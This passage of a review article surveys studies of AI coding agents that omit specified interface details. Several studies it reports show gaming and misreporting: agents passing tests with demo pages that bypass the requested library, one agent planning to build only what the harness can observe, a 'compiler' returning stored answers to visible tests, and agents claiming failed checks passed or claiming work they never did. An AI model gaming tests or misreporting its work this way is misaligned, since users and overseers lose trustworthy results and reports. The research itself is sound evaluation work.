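Some of the models could not take video and received two frames per second instead. Those frames are 500 milliseconds apart, so a 200-millisecond movement can start and finish between them. A coding agent that has the video file can extract more frames. Zhang and colleagues tested three agents, giving each either the video or the same sparse frames, and compared them with single attempts by the models they run on.

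| Agent and model | With sparse frames | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.8 Max | Better on all eight scores | Better on all eight |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Worse on all eight | Better on all eight, by 7.9–21.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse on six | Worse on seven |

According to the records of its work, Codex often shrank the video frames, tiled them (for instance, nine to an image), and looked only at these sheets. The shrinking may have removed fine detail and small changes between frames, which could explain why Codex gained nothing from the video. When the researchers told it to inspect each frame at full size as well, its static scores rose by 7.3–22.0% and its animation scores by 11.6–15.6%.

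In the log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, Codex returned its page without ever viewing it. They then gave it a tool that records the page as a video, so that it could compare its page with the original and revise the code. Animation scores rose by a further 4.0–7.0%, while static scores changed by −0.3% to 2.5%. With both changes, Codex beat Claude Fable 5.1 on six of the eight scores, although it ran on an older, lower-scoring model.

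The researchers wrote the instruction about frames after studying Codex's behaviour on this benchmark, and they treat both changes as ways to locate the problem, not as finished methods. They tested the changes on only one agent. More frames alone may not help much. When Ji and colleagues raised the frame rate for Gemini 3 Flash from one frame every two seconds to 16 per second, its motion score rose by at most 0.04.

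### Matching a recording or meeting a written limit

A video and a written limit need different checks. Suppose a tester has a recording of the to-do list in which the row starts moving at the deletion and moves steadily for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the results of the velocity formula for the four versions from the start of the section, over the first 300 milliseconds. It also shows the results of the earlier pass-or-fail test, which accepts 150 to 250 milliseconds between the row's first movement and its final position.

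| Version | Velocity score against the recording | Test of the 200 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 200 ms | 1.00 | Pass |
| Slowing to a stop, 200 ms | 0.87 | Pass |
| Steady, 300 ms | 0.56 | Fail |
| Wait of 100 ms, then steady for 200 ms | 0.33 | Pass |

The third version breaks the limit but has a higher similarity score than the fourth, which meets it, so no cut-off on the score can accept the fourth version and reject the third.

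If the recording is the specification, the fourth version's low score is fair, because the row in the recording starts moving at once and the fourth version's row waits. Partial credit makes sense because no single number captures the whole movement. But the written clause doesn't specify delay or easing, so a program can use any values for them and still satisfy it. A designer who objects to the wait can add a clause that limits it.

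The test's 50-millisecond limit also requires more precise measurement than *AnimWeb-Bench* does. The benchmark records 30 frames per second, so a 200-millisecond movement takes up six frames. A tester who misjudged its start and end by one frame each could be wrong by 67 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. The benchmark can tolerate this error because it averages over whole trajectories.

Some evaluations combine written limits into a general score. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) rates responsive design by showing a model screenshots from a phone or tablet and asking it for a score from 1 to 5. The criteria include no sideways scrolling and touch targets (the areas a finger has to hit) of at least 44 pixels. A page with 40-pixel buttons could still score well if everything else looked right, and the score alone would not show which limit it had broken.

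### A checklist for layout

Layout suits pass-or-fail checks because people can inspect most of it on a still screen. *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes mobile-app code at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. To evaluate it, engineers listed the controls on each generated screen, compared them with the Figma design and recorded a pass or a fail for each applicable check. The paper defines fidelity as the share of checks passed.

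The checks fall into four groups: the framework of the page, such as whether a scrolling list uses the platform's own list component; the spacing and alignment between elements; their sizes, including how text wraps; and styling, such as colours, borders and fonts.

| Screen | Checks | Failed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji search | 36 | 4 | 89% |
| Friend selection | 57 | 6 | 89% |
| Direct-message settings | 34 | 4 | 88% |
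| Profile pop-up | 18 | 3 | 83% |

On the emoji screen, the close button and the placeholder text had the wrong colours, the rows were too close together, and a container had rounded corners that were not in the design. Wang and colleagues report that most failures on the four screens were fine-grained errors like these, rather than missing sections or wrong page structure. They don't say how many failures were of each kind.

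Four small changes to one company's app are too few to predict how the system would do elsewhere. The percentages are also fragile, because one more failure on the profile pop-up would have lowered its fidelity from 83% to 78%. The people who built the system also designed the evaluation. They describe the judges as professional client-side engineers but do not state how many there were, how often they agreed or whether any had worked on the system.

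The checklist covers only appearance. To test behaviour, Wang and colleagues used 20 other cases with written requirements, such as pulling a list down to refresh it or selecting the right tab by default. Engineers judged 15 of the 20 correct, although other engineers had already fixed obvious errors during generation.

### When the screen width changes

A screen that passes such a checklist at one width can fail at another. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pages that eight generators, including the commercial tools v0 and Cursor as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, had built from screenshots of 60 webpages. Removing blank and broken pages, and layouts that depended on interactive parts such as collapsible menus, left 254 pages. The researchers opened each page in nine combinations of browser and device, six on desktop computers and three on phones.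 Two experienced web developers then compared the results with how the page looked in Chrome on Windows. A page that rearranged itself sensibly for a phone counted as correct.

Of the 203 generated pages in the main analysis, 139 (68%) had at least one failure. The rate was 40% for 60 pages written by people, though these were not all versions of the same designs. Almost all the failures appeared between desktop and phone, with 67.5% of the generated pages failing only across devices and 1.0% only across browsers.

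Pages from v0 failed in 5 of 19 cases, and pages that GPT-5.1 wrote directly failed in all 43. Yet a model that rated the pages' overall quality scored GPT-5.1's higher, averaging 8.6 out of 15, compared with 6.9 for v0's.

In 42.1% of the failing comparisons, the phone showed the whole desktop page shrunk until the text was too small to read. The most common cause was a missing or misused viewport tag, which accounted for 64 of the 139 failing pages (46.0%). This line of HTML tells a phone how wide to make the page. Without it, the phone's browser lays the page out at desktop width and then scales it down. In addition, 41 pages had rows of elements that could not wrap onto a second line, and 27 had fixed widths or other fixed dimensions. Some pages had more than one cause. The models used code meant for adaptable layouts in 97.5% of the cases, but they often left it incomplete.

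The same omission would break the to-do list, and an earlier test could miss it. Suppose an agent writes the 600-pixel rule for the undo bar correctly but omits the viewport tag. In a desktop window 599 pixels wide, the bar fills the width and the test passes. On a phone, the browser lays out the page as if the screen were much wider than 600 pixels, so the user sees a tiny bar at the bottom right. The tester needs to run the check on a phone or in a browser that imitates how phones treat the tag.

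Guo, Xiao and colleagues also built a program that detects these failures from a page's structure and screenshots. On 408 new comparisons, it found 89% of the failures, and 92% of the failures it reported were real. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 performed nearly as well when given only the page structure, but both did worse when also given the screenshots.

Their study has two limits as evidence about specification fidelity. It compared desktop screens with phones but tested no widths in between, so it would miss a layout that changed at 768 pixels instead of 600. The prompts also did not require pages to work on phones, so the failures were missing details that nobody had specified, even if most users would expect them.

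*Figma2Code* (2026) told models to make their layouts responsive, meaning able to adapt to the screen, but judged the result from the code without resizing any page. One measure was the share of elements with absolute or fixed positions, on the assumption that these adapt badly. GPT-5 produced the closest visual copies and placed 14.4% of elements this way, while Llama 4 Scout, whose copies were among the least accurate, placed 1.4% this way. This measure would count against a correct undo bar, which has to stay at the bottom of the screen as the user scrolls. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaoD2C-Bench*, make the same objection about elements that are meant to overlap.

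One benchmark records which layout rules each design requires. Two frontend engineers annotated 2,861 designs from Alibaba's shopping platforms, marking for example whether a row of buttons should spread out to fill its container or stay together in the centre. At a single screen width, a page built with the wrong rule can look identical to one built with the right rule. Eight models wrote code for 421 of the designs. They averaged 80 out of 100 for appearance, but only 23% for alignment rules and 32% for positioning. These percentages are F1 scores, which fall both when a model misses a required rule and when it applies a wrong one.

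In that test, the models had to infer the rules from the design. Shi and colleagues also ran a version that supplied the engineers' annotations, to test whether models follow a specification. With the annotations, GPT-5.4's score rose from 27% to 49% on alignment and from 33% to 58% on positioning, but it still failed to follow many of the rules it was given. Its appearance score was 85 in both versions.

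## Why agents leave out details they were given

GPT-5.4 broke many of the layout rules that Shi and colleagues gave it, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the omissions. An agent may never open the file that contains a detail, may read it and not act on it, or may build the detail correctly and then destroy it in a later edit. It may finish without noticing that anything is missing. Adar and colleagues also mention the possibility that standing instructions in the harness favour simple solutions.

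### Skipping the design files

The prompt in *VISTA* requires the agent to look at the picture of the design, the structure file and the written description before writing each web page. Afterwards, the agent must audit the page by rereading the description, going through the structure file, reopening the picture and searching its own code for every named element. Under the prompt, leaving out a visual section counts as "a hard failure".

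Agents often ignored these steps. Guo and colleagues found that 44.5% of the development traces had no record of the agent opening a screenshot, 20.9% had no record of it reading a structure file, and 73.0% had no page-by-page audit. The agent's checks were incomplete in 27.2% of the traces, and in 8.3% it claimed that a failed check had passed.

An inability to read images doesn't explain the omissions. Codex accepts images, yet it opened no screenshots in 71.1% of its traces, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. Agents also followed some instructions well. When a task prescribed a web framework (the ready-made code a site is built on), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 88.3% of runs. Choosing a framework is a single decision at the start, whereas the audit requires going back over every page when the code already seems to work. That may be why agents do one and skip the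 other, though nobody has tested it.

The traces show how often agents skipped a step but not how much that affected their results, which can only be roughly estimated from the published scores. On the Web, the five systems that ran in Codex averaged 0.66 for placing controls correctly, and the six in Claude Code or Cursor averaged 0.67, although Codex opened screenshots far less often. The groups used different models, so skipping the screenshots could still have lowered scores. However, an agent can place a button using only the positions in the structure file, which may explain why the averages were so close.

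The pictures matter even less for interaction details such as a five-second undo period. In *VISTA*, the written task description covers what a control should do. The researchers attached it to the agent's prompt, so an agent that opened no files would still have received it. The audit looks only for missing elements, so it would not have caught a button that does nothing.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether extra design information helps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the Web applications from text alone, from text and screenshots, and from text, screenshots and structure files. The typical number of tool calls rose from 53.5 to 69.3 and then to 71.5, but the joint scores barely changed. Adding screenshots raised the score by 0.007, and adding structure files lowered it by 0.023.

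This is weak evidence that the extra files are useless. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding screenshots runs from −0.092 to +0.107, and these two models score about 0.41 with all the files. So the screenshots could have raised the scores by about a quarter without the experiment detecting it.

### Knowing a requirement without acting on it

An agent that never learned about the undo bar delivers the same program as one that read about it and left it out. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to tell these two failures apart. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent rebuilds an open-source project, and hidden tests then feed the result various inputs and compare the outputs. None of the tasks involves a graphical interface.

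The researchers wrote a complete requirements document for each project, averaging about 6,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then made three reduced versions. The first is a short request of a few hundred tokens, the second restores some of the missing points, and the third keeps most of the original. An agent can ask a simulated client up to 16 questions. The client is a model that may answer only from the hidden requirements, and a log records which of them its answers revealed.

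Among agents starting from the shortest version, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, 38.2%, after its questions had uncovered 69.6% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% after its questions had uncovered 73.7%. Because tests and requirements are different units, the gap between these percentages does not measure how many requirements the agents dropped.

In a more direct comparison on 50 of the smaller projects, the researchers attached every hidden answer to the short request before the agent started, so it had nothing left to find out. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 still did worse than they did with the complete document, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did not. Since both versions contained essentially the same requirements, the four models that did worse seem to have had trouble using requirements given as scattered answers rather than as one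 organised text.

Learning more requirements also did not reliably lead to better programs. When GLM-5.1 could ask 24 questions instead of 16, the share of hidden requirements it uncovered rose from 63.8% to 71.4%, but its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 34.4%. GPT-5.5 uncovered slightly more requirements in the open-source harness OpenHands than in Claude Code (76.8% against 73.2%) but passed far fewer tests (31.5% against 53.3%). The harness therefore affects whether a requirement the agent knows about ends up in the program.

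The largest improvement came from putting example tests in the agent's workspace as files it could run. GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it uncovered slightly fewer hidden requirements. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent benefited from being able to run the examples and debug its code. That is plausible, but some of the gain may have come from extra information, because agents with the files had every example while the others had to ask for them. The measure of uncovered requirements appears not to count the examples, so it may not reflect this difference.

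The failures were more often wrong behaviour than missing behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 produced at least one wrong output in 387 of the 480 projects, and in 120 it produced no output for some of the tests. An undo bar that lasts three seconds is closer to a wrong output, and an absent bar is closer to a missing one. Interfaces may have a different mix of failures, because a page can lack a swipe gesture, whereas a program that returns an answer has to return something.

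### Losing a detail in a later edit

People rarely ask for a whole application in one message. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) simulates 100 ten-request conversations in which a user asks for a website and then for changes to it. In one, the user asks for a blog with a comment section, and next for a "like" button on every comment. A model plays the user and fits each request to the current state of the site, either in text or by drawing on a screenshot. The tested model answers each request with new code. An AI agent then operates the finished sites to check them against 3,676 test cases. The agent agreed with human judges about 80% of the time.

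The forgetting rate measures how much of the early work is gone by the end:

forgetting rate = 1 − A / B

Of the tests for the first nine requests, B is the number that passed right after the model handled the corresponding request, and A is the number that pass on the final site.

Suppose a user requests the features of the to-do list one at a time, and six of the early clauses pass when the model first builds them. Adding an undo bar later breaks the swipe, so five pass at the end and the forgetting rate is 1 − 5/6, or 17%. The rate measures net change, so it can hide losses. If the same edit also repaired an early clause that had failed at first, six would pass at the end and the rate would be zero, even though the swipe had broken.

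| Model | Forgetting rate, text requests | Forgetting rate, drawn requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5% | 6.2% |

Across all 20 models, the rate for text requests ranged from 4.5% to 46.9%. These models are all old, and they answered with code, without a coding agent's tools for searching and editing files. An agent that changes ten lines of a file has fewer chances to lose the rest than a model that rewrites the whole page. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current agents, though features may still disappear in the same way.

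Features typically disappeared when several requests concerned the same part of the site, such as different buttons in one section. The requests were compatible, but the model replaced the earlier code instead of adding to it. Wu, Xue and colleagues distinguish this from the general decline in some models' performance on long inputs. Claude 4 Sonnet showed that decline and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did not, but all three dropped features.

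The researchers' experiments with GPT-4o and text requests suggest that the model could usually keep an old feature when reminded of it. Repeating all the earlier requests each time cut the forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. In the researchers' own method, an AI agent tries out the site, checks it against every request so far and reports problems, and the model then rewrites the site. This cut the rate to 0.4%, but the rate was still 16.1% when the agent checked only the newest request.

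A critic that read the conversation but never saw the site also reduced forgetting to about zero. However, the finished sites passed fewer tests than sites built with a critic that had used them (58.8% against 65.3%), so reminders alone did not fix the other faults. When requests were drawn, the full method only reduced GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 8.0% to 7.2%. The researchers think the critic had trouble understanding the drawings too.

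### Handling many requirements at once

An agent is likely to miss something in a long specification even if it is careful with each clause. If it satisfies each clause with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies all n with probability pⁿ. At 95% per clause, it would deliver a complete to-do list with eight clauses 66% of the time, but a project with 100 clauses only 0.6% of the time. In *ICAE-Bench*, each model passed all the tests for between 1 and 13 of the 480 projects.

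That calculation assumes p stays the same as the specification grows. If the agent also gives less attention to each clause when there are more of them, results on long specifications would be even worse. *FRONTALK* offers some indirect evidence because it also gave each model all ten requests in a single prompt, which averaged about 940 words and came with about 37 test cases.

Thirteen of the 20 models passed more tests when given everything at once than in the ten-step conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 77.5% with everything at once and 45.5% step by step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better step by step, passing 75.0% compared with 57.2% at once. So dividing the work into small requests does not reliably prevent omissions. Each step is easier, but it is also another chance to overwrite something. The researchers did not vary the number of requests, so the comparison can't show how quickly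 compliance falls as requirements accumulate.

### Failing to notice an absence

An agent can find a broken button by clicking it, but nothing on the screen shows that a swipe gesture is missing. If agents are generally worse at noticing what is absent than at checking what is present, they would miss such details even when reviewing their own work.

The closest measurement is of how agents review written designs. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 agents on early proposals for changes to seven large software projects, including Linux and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Each agent had to identify a proposal's weaknesses and suggest revisions. The researchers compared its answers with the problems the projects' own experts had raised. One Kubernetes proposal let an application divide its processes into groups but didn't specify whether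 one group could start running if another could not.

Omissions like this made up 58.0% of the weaknesses that the experts found. Agents detected 22.8% of them on average, a lower rate than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that would not solve the problem. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because agents got no credit for pointing out real gaps that the experts had not discussed.

An agent checking the to-do list has an easier task than the agents in *SLR-Eval*, because it can go through eight written clauses one by one, while they had to think of a clause that nobody had written. The *SLR-Eval* result is better evidence of whether agents can fill gaps in a specification than of why they leave out details that are in it.

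### How much a better specification helps

Some developers would blame the specification before the agent. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested how much a more explicit specification helps. The researchers randomly divided 72 people with training in software requirements into three groups of 24. Everyone used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two small Python programs. One suggested meeting times, and the other decided whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. Everyone writing the same program got the same short task description, but the groups had to write down different things before coding. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

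| What participants wrote first | Average number of tests failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.54 |
| Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions | 19.67 |
| A longer list, including rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules | 11.38 |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. The three groups differed clearly in a simple comparison (p < 0.001). The researchers also fitted a model that adjusts for the task. In that model, the expected number of failures with the long template was 0.48 times the number with no template (95% interval 0.24 to 0.93), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.205). The long template probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

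Participants who used the long template still failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 24 passed them all. For tests of omitted constraints, the failure rate fell from 76% to 51%. Onagh and Nayebi point out that filling in a template makes people plan, so the benefit may have come from the planning as well as the written text.

Some of the details never reached the model. Participants with the long template mentioned only 60% of their written requirements in their prompts, and those with the short template mentioned 45%. These figures are rough because the AI classifier that produced them agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time. A user who writes a requirement in a document but leaves it out of the prompt may later blame the model for ignoring it.

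The templates also changed how much people trusted the result. Those who wrote nothing overestimated their programs' test scores by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22. When the researchers added a new requirement, eight of the 72 programs lost behaviour that had worked before. This was much milder than the forgetting in *FRONTALK*, but it followed one change to a small program, with a person supervising.

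The experiment used an older chatbot to write small functions without an interface. Many of the hidden tests also checked sensible rules missing from the task description, so the experiment mostly measures the harm done by incomplete descriptions. It can't show how often a current agent omits a stated detail such as "an undo bar stays for 5 seconds".

### Who should supply the missing detail?

In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor argues that a useful agent should supply some details without being told. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the program developers use to keep a history of their files. The result passed some simple tests, but a closer look revealed four issues. Two broke written instructions, including one that switching to another branch (a separate line of work) must update the user's files to match it. Gabor considered a third issue a defensible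 design choice.

The last issue was that the program could save and modify files outside the folder it was supposed to manage, which the instructions did not forbid. Gabor thinks it would be unfair for a benchmark to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never received. But a benchmark that spells out every such rule tests only whether an agent can follow instructions, and an agent replacing a human developer would have to think of such rules on its own. A newer model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better on average but still allowed access to outside files in 75% of a small number of runs. One reader replied that a reasonable developer might also leave this protection out of a first version, especially if they didn't know what the program was for.

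A different view is that the user has to supply the precision, and that doing so is most of the work of programming. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, examines the specification for Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI presents the specification as a document that an agent can build the program from. Gonzalez found that it contains database fields, formulas and whole algorithms, and argues that any specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program will resemble code.

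Gonzalez also gave the specification to Claude Code and asked for a version in Haskell. The program had several bugs, and after she prompted Claude to fix them, it still made no progress on the simple test job of creating an empty repository. She blames the specification, but one failed attempt can't show whether the specification was vague or the agent didn't follow it.

Her other example weakens the case against specifications. YAML, a common format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it, so more detail evidently doesn't guarantee that a specification will be followed. The Symphony document is also only a sixth as long as the version of the program that OpenAI supplies with it. That is long for a specification, but it would still save a reader a good deal of work.

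A third position is that nobody can write the full specification first, because people discover what they want by trying the software. The 1982 paper on the intertwining of specification and implementation made this argument about software in general. It applies well to interfaces, since a designer may need to try a swipe on a phone before deciding on a 40% threshold. Wu, Xue and colleagues likewise observe that requests emerge during a conversation and that users cannot reliably write them all in advance.

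If the user hasn't worked out the details, the agent has to help, and GPT-4o was bad at this. It passed 56.0% of the tests when the simulated user gave detailed requests, 23.9% when the user answered direct questions but volunteered nothing, and 16.4% when the user mostly chose between options the model offered. All the conversations had the same number of turns, so turns spent on questions left fewer for building.

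All three positions concern details that a specification leaves out or leaves vague. The table applies them to omissions described in this section and earlier ones.

| Observed failure | Was the detail specified? | Position that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The Git clone could change files outside its folder | No | The agent should supply obvious details |
| Generated pages were unreadable on phones | No | The agent should supply obvious details |
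| A program returned error code 1 and the test expected 2 | Only that there must be an error | The specification needs more precision |
| A rebuilt Spellburst lacked a feature that its paper never described | No | The specification needs more precision |
| The Git clone did not update files when the user switched branches | Yes | None |
| Buttons with a described function did nothing | Yes | None |
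| GPT-5.4 broke alignment rules that it had received | Yes | None |

No observed failure in the table belongs to the third position, because a benchmark's requirements are fixed before the agent starts and therefore exclude any that someone discovers later. The nearest example is the hypothetical ninth clause for the to-do list, about closing the page just after a deletion.

The omission of specified details in the last three rows is harder to excuse. In the *SpecFirst* study of command-line programs, the largest group of failures also involved behaviour that the specification had described correctly. Descriptions can vary widely, and a sentence about a button in a long document may be easier to miss than a line of code. The results from *ICAE-Bench* also suggest that organisation matters. These factors could explain why the agent failed, but they don't make the specification wrong.

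The bin-icon version of the to-do list belongs with those last three rows. Its specification is only eight clauses long and states every detail that this version lacks.

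## What agents build when they can run the tests

One possible remedy for missing details is to give the agent tests to run as it works. Such tests helped GLM-5.1 considerably when it rebuilt open-source projects. But an interface test shows only that something on the screen behaved as required. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines agents that could pass such tests without building what the user had requested.

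The three Microsoft researchers had agents rebuild a data table in which users can sort columns, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original is about 5,800 lines of code written for the web toolkit React. It belongs to Fluent UI, a set of interface components that Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. The agents had to reproduce it for another toolkit, Angular, as a library that other developers can build into their own applications. They were told to produce "standalone, reusable building blocks" and not "monolithic demos".

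### A running program as the specification

The agents could read and run the original. Under their instructions, it was correct wherever the written description was ambiguous, and even its bugs were part of the specification. An agent unsure what happens on a third click on a column heading could check the original, so a gap in the written description is a poor excuse for a missing behaviour. Ma and colleagues also argue that the agents could not have memorised the answer, because their training data contains no Angular library with these exact components. That is plausible, but they give no direct evidence.

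The researchers scored the results with 222 Playwright tests, each of which operates the table in a browser and checks one behaviour, such as whether the sort arrow moves to the column the user clicked. The original passes all 222, so a faithful copy would too. Agents with access to the tests could run them but saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not its code.

A library's components can't be clicked until a page displays them, so the tests used a demonstration page that the agent had to build. That page should call the library, as a customer's application would, but the tests would also pass if the agent wrote the sorting code directly into the page.

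The agent ran in GitHub Copilot CLI, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. Under the first, the agent had no access to the tests. Under the second, it could run them but was warned to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". Under the third, it could run them without that warning and was told to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

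The table gives each run's score out of 222. The numbers in brackets show how many of four main parts of the table worked without the library's code.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Tests, without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

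### Real but incomplete libraries

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with unit tests that did not exercise the interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic. That library scored 189, the best of the six, but failed 33 tests.

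These scores are slightly uncertain. None of the six runs delivered a page that the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each library, modelled on the original's examples. An early version of one page supplied navigation that the library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148. The researchers estimated the remaining error at one to eight tests per run.

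### The audit and the ablation

With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. To find out whether the libraries accounted for these scores, Ma and colleagues audited selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation in each program. Each feature has to keep track of something that changes during use, such as which rows the user has selected.

For each part, the audit checks whether the library has code that stores and updates this information, and whether the page that the tests operated calls that code. A part is used if the page calls the code, unused if the library has the code but the page never calls it, and missing if the library has no such code. A script counts the calls and treats any matching name as a call, so its errors tend to favour the agent.

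Of the 48 parts in these 12 runs, 12 were unused and eight were missing. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library. The file passed 221 tests, and the model's final message listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had built. An unused part is harder to notice than a missing one because a reviewer who opens the library finds the expected code.

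The researchers confirmed these verdicts with an ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what depends on it. They replaced the relevant library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that part.

| Library code disabled | Audit verdict | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, GPT-5.5 | Unused | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Resizing, Claude | Used | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
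| Keyboard navigation, Claude | Used | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard navigation, GPT-5.5 | Used | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

The two programs in the resizing rows had both scored 222 under the same condition. Disabling the resizing code broke 12 tests in Claude's program, because its page relied on the library to change the column widths, but none in GPT-5.5's, because its page had its own copy of that code. The researchers also disabled each of the 12 unused parts in turn, and no test result changed.

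The method resembles mutation testing, except that the checks were known to respond to the behaviour. If a result stayed the same, the behaviour came from somewhere else.

The ablation does not show whether the unused code works. Ma and colleagues scored these runs only on the agents' own pages, so an application built on one of the unused libraries might pass nearly all the tests or very few. They could have checked this by writing their own page for each library, as they did for the runs without tests.

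### Two agents and one exceptional run

GPT-5.5 left parts unused or missing in five of its six runs with test access, 16 parts in all. Claude did so in two of six, four parts in all, and only when the instructions lacked the warning. This is at best weak evidence of a difference between the agents, because a split at least as uneven as five runs against two would occur about a quarter of the time if both were equally prone to the problem.

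Claude's better runs also lacked files that it had produced without the tests. Without the tests, each of its libraries came with 10 or 11 files of unit tests and the file that developers need to publish an Angular package. With the tests, none of its six deliveries had either, including the four in which the page used the library throughout, even though these runs took much longer (65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 without the tests).

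In GPT-5.5's exceptional run, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the help text once, built a library and stopped after about nine minutes. The library scored 161, within the range of the runs without access. Ma and colleagues infer that the problem comes from running the tests rather than having access to them, but one run is weak evidence for this. The agent also built no demonstration page, so it could only put the behaviour in the library, and the audit could not have found a page that bypassed the library.

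One agent's plan fits their explanation better. In a run that left three parts missing, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Some parts may also be easier to bypass than others. Selection was unused or missing in seven runs, but keyboard navigation was unused or missing in only one. The researchers suggest a possible reason, which they have not tested: in the original, selection is a set of values that a page could easily hold itself, while navigation is code that attaches to the table's elements.

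The experiment shows that agents can pass almost every test without delivering the requested library, but with one task, two agents and three runs per condition, it is too small to show how often they do. It also does not isolate the effect of the tests, because agents with access to them also received the original's example pages and had to build a demonstration page before they could run anything. Either difference could have drawn their attention away from the library. Both models now have newer versions.

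*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in coding agents that built and extended other AI agents. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered an extension, some of the new capabilities were absent, never called or only partly implemented. The paper doesn't count these cases separately, so the share that was present but never called is unknown. The researchers also compared 61 final reports with the agents' own records and found nine that claimed work the records contradicted.

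### Visible tests and withheld tests

The Microsoft agents could run every test they were scored on. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents one set of tests to work with and withheld another. The 30 tasks are systems programs, ranging from a reader for a common data format (1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (110,000 lines). Although the paper is not about interfaces, its method also applies to them.

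The visible tests check features one at a time, and the withheld tests combine them as a real user would. In the task of building a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a withheld test asks for both in a single query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and the reference program passes both sets. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

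gap = visible pass rate − withheld pass rate

One agent built a database that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its withheld tests. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the code for grouping rows could not find the columns that a join had added. A to-do list could fail in the same way if Undo restored tasks deleted with the bin icon but not tasks deleted by swiping.

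Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the withheld tests varied widely. The average gap between Claude Code's visible and withheld test scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which version of the code to improve next. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no gap reached zero, and further rounds of improvement did not reliably help.

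The gap grew with program size, by 28 points for every tenfold increase according to the paper's summary and by 27 according to its detailed results. The 27-point figure is for the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grew, but the paper doesn't give a rate for it. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Sparser testing may explain part of the trend. Tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, about one for every 100 lines. Those with reference programs over 25,000 lines have 54, or one for every 840 lines. An agent building a large program therefore gets much less guidance about each part of it.

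Showing the agent more demanding tests had mixed results. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 withheld tests, each worth nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On a C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

### Is this reward hacking?

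Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the purpose behind it. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any positive gap. They argue that the withheld tests add no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

Some of what they found clearly deserves the name. One agent's "compiler" recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. The surrounding program selected it over an earlier, genuine compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. But the researchers report that deliberate exploits were rare. They describe the database that could not combine its features as a common kind of failure and accept that it was not deliberate.

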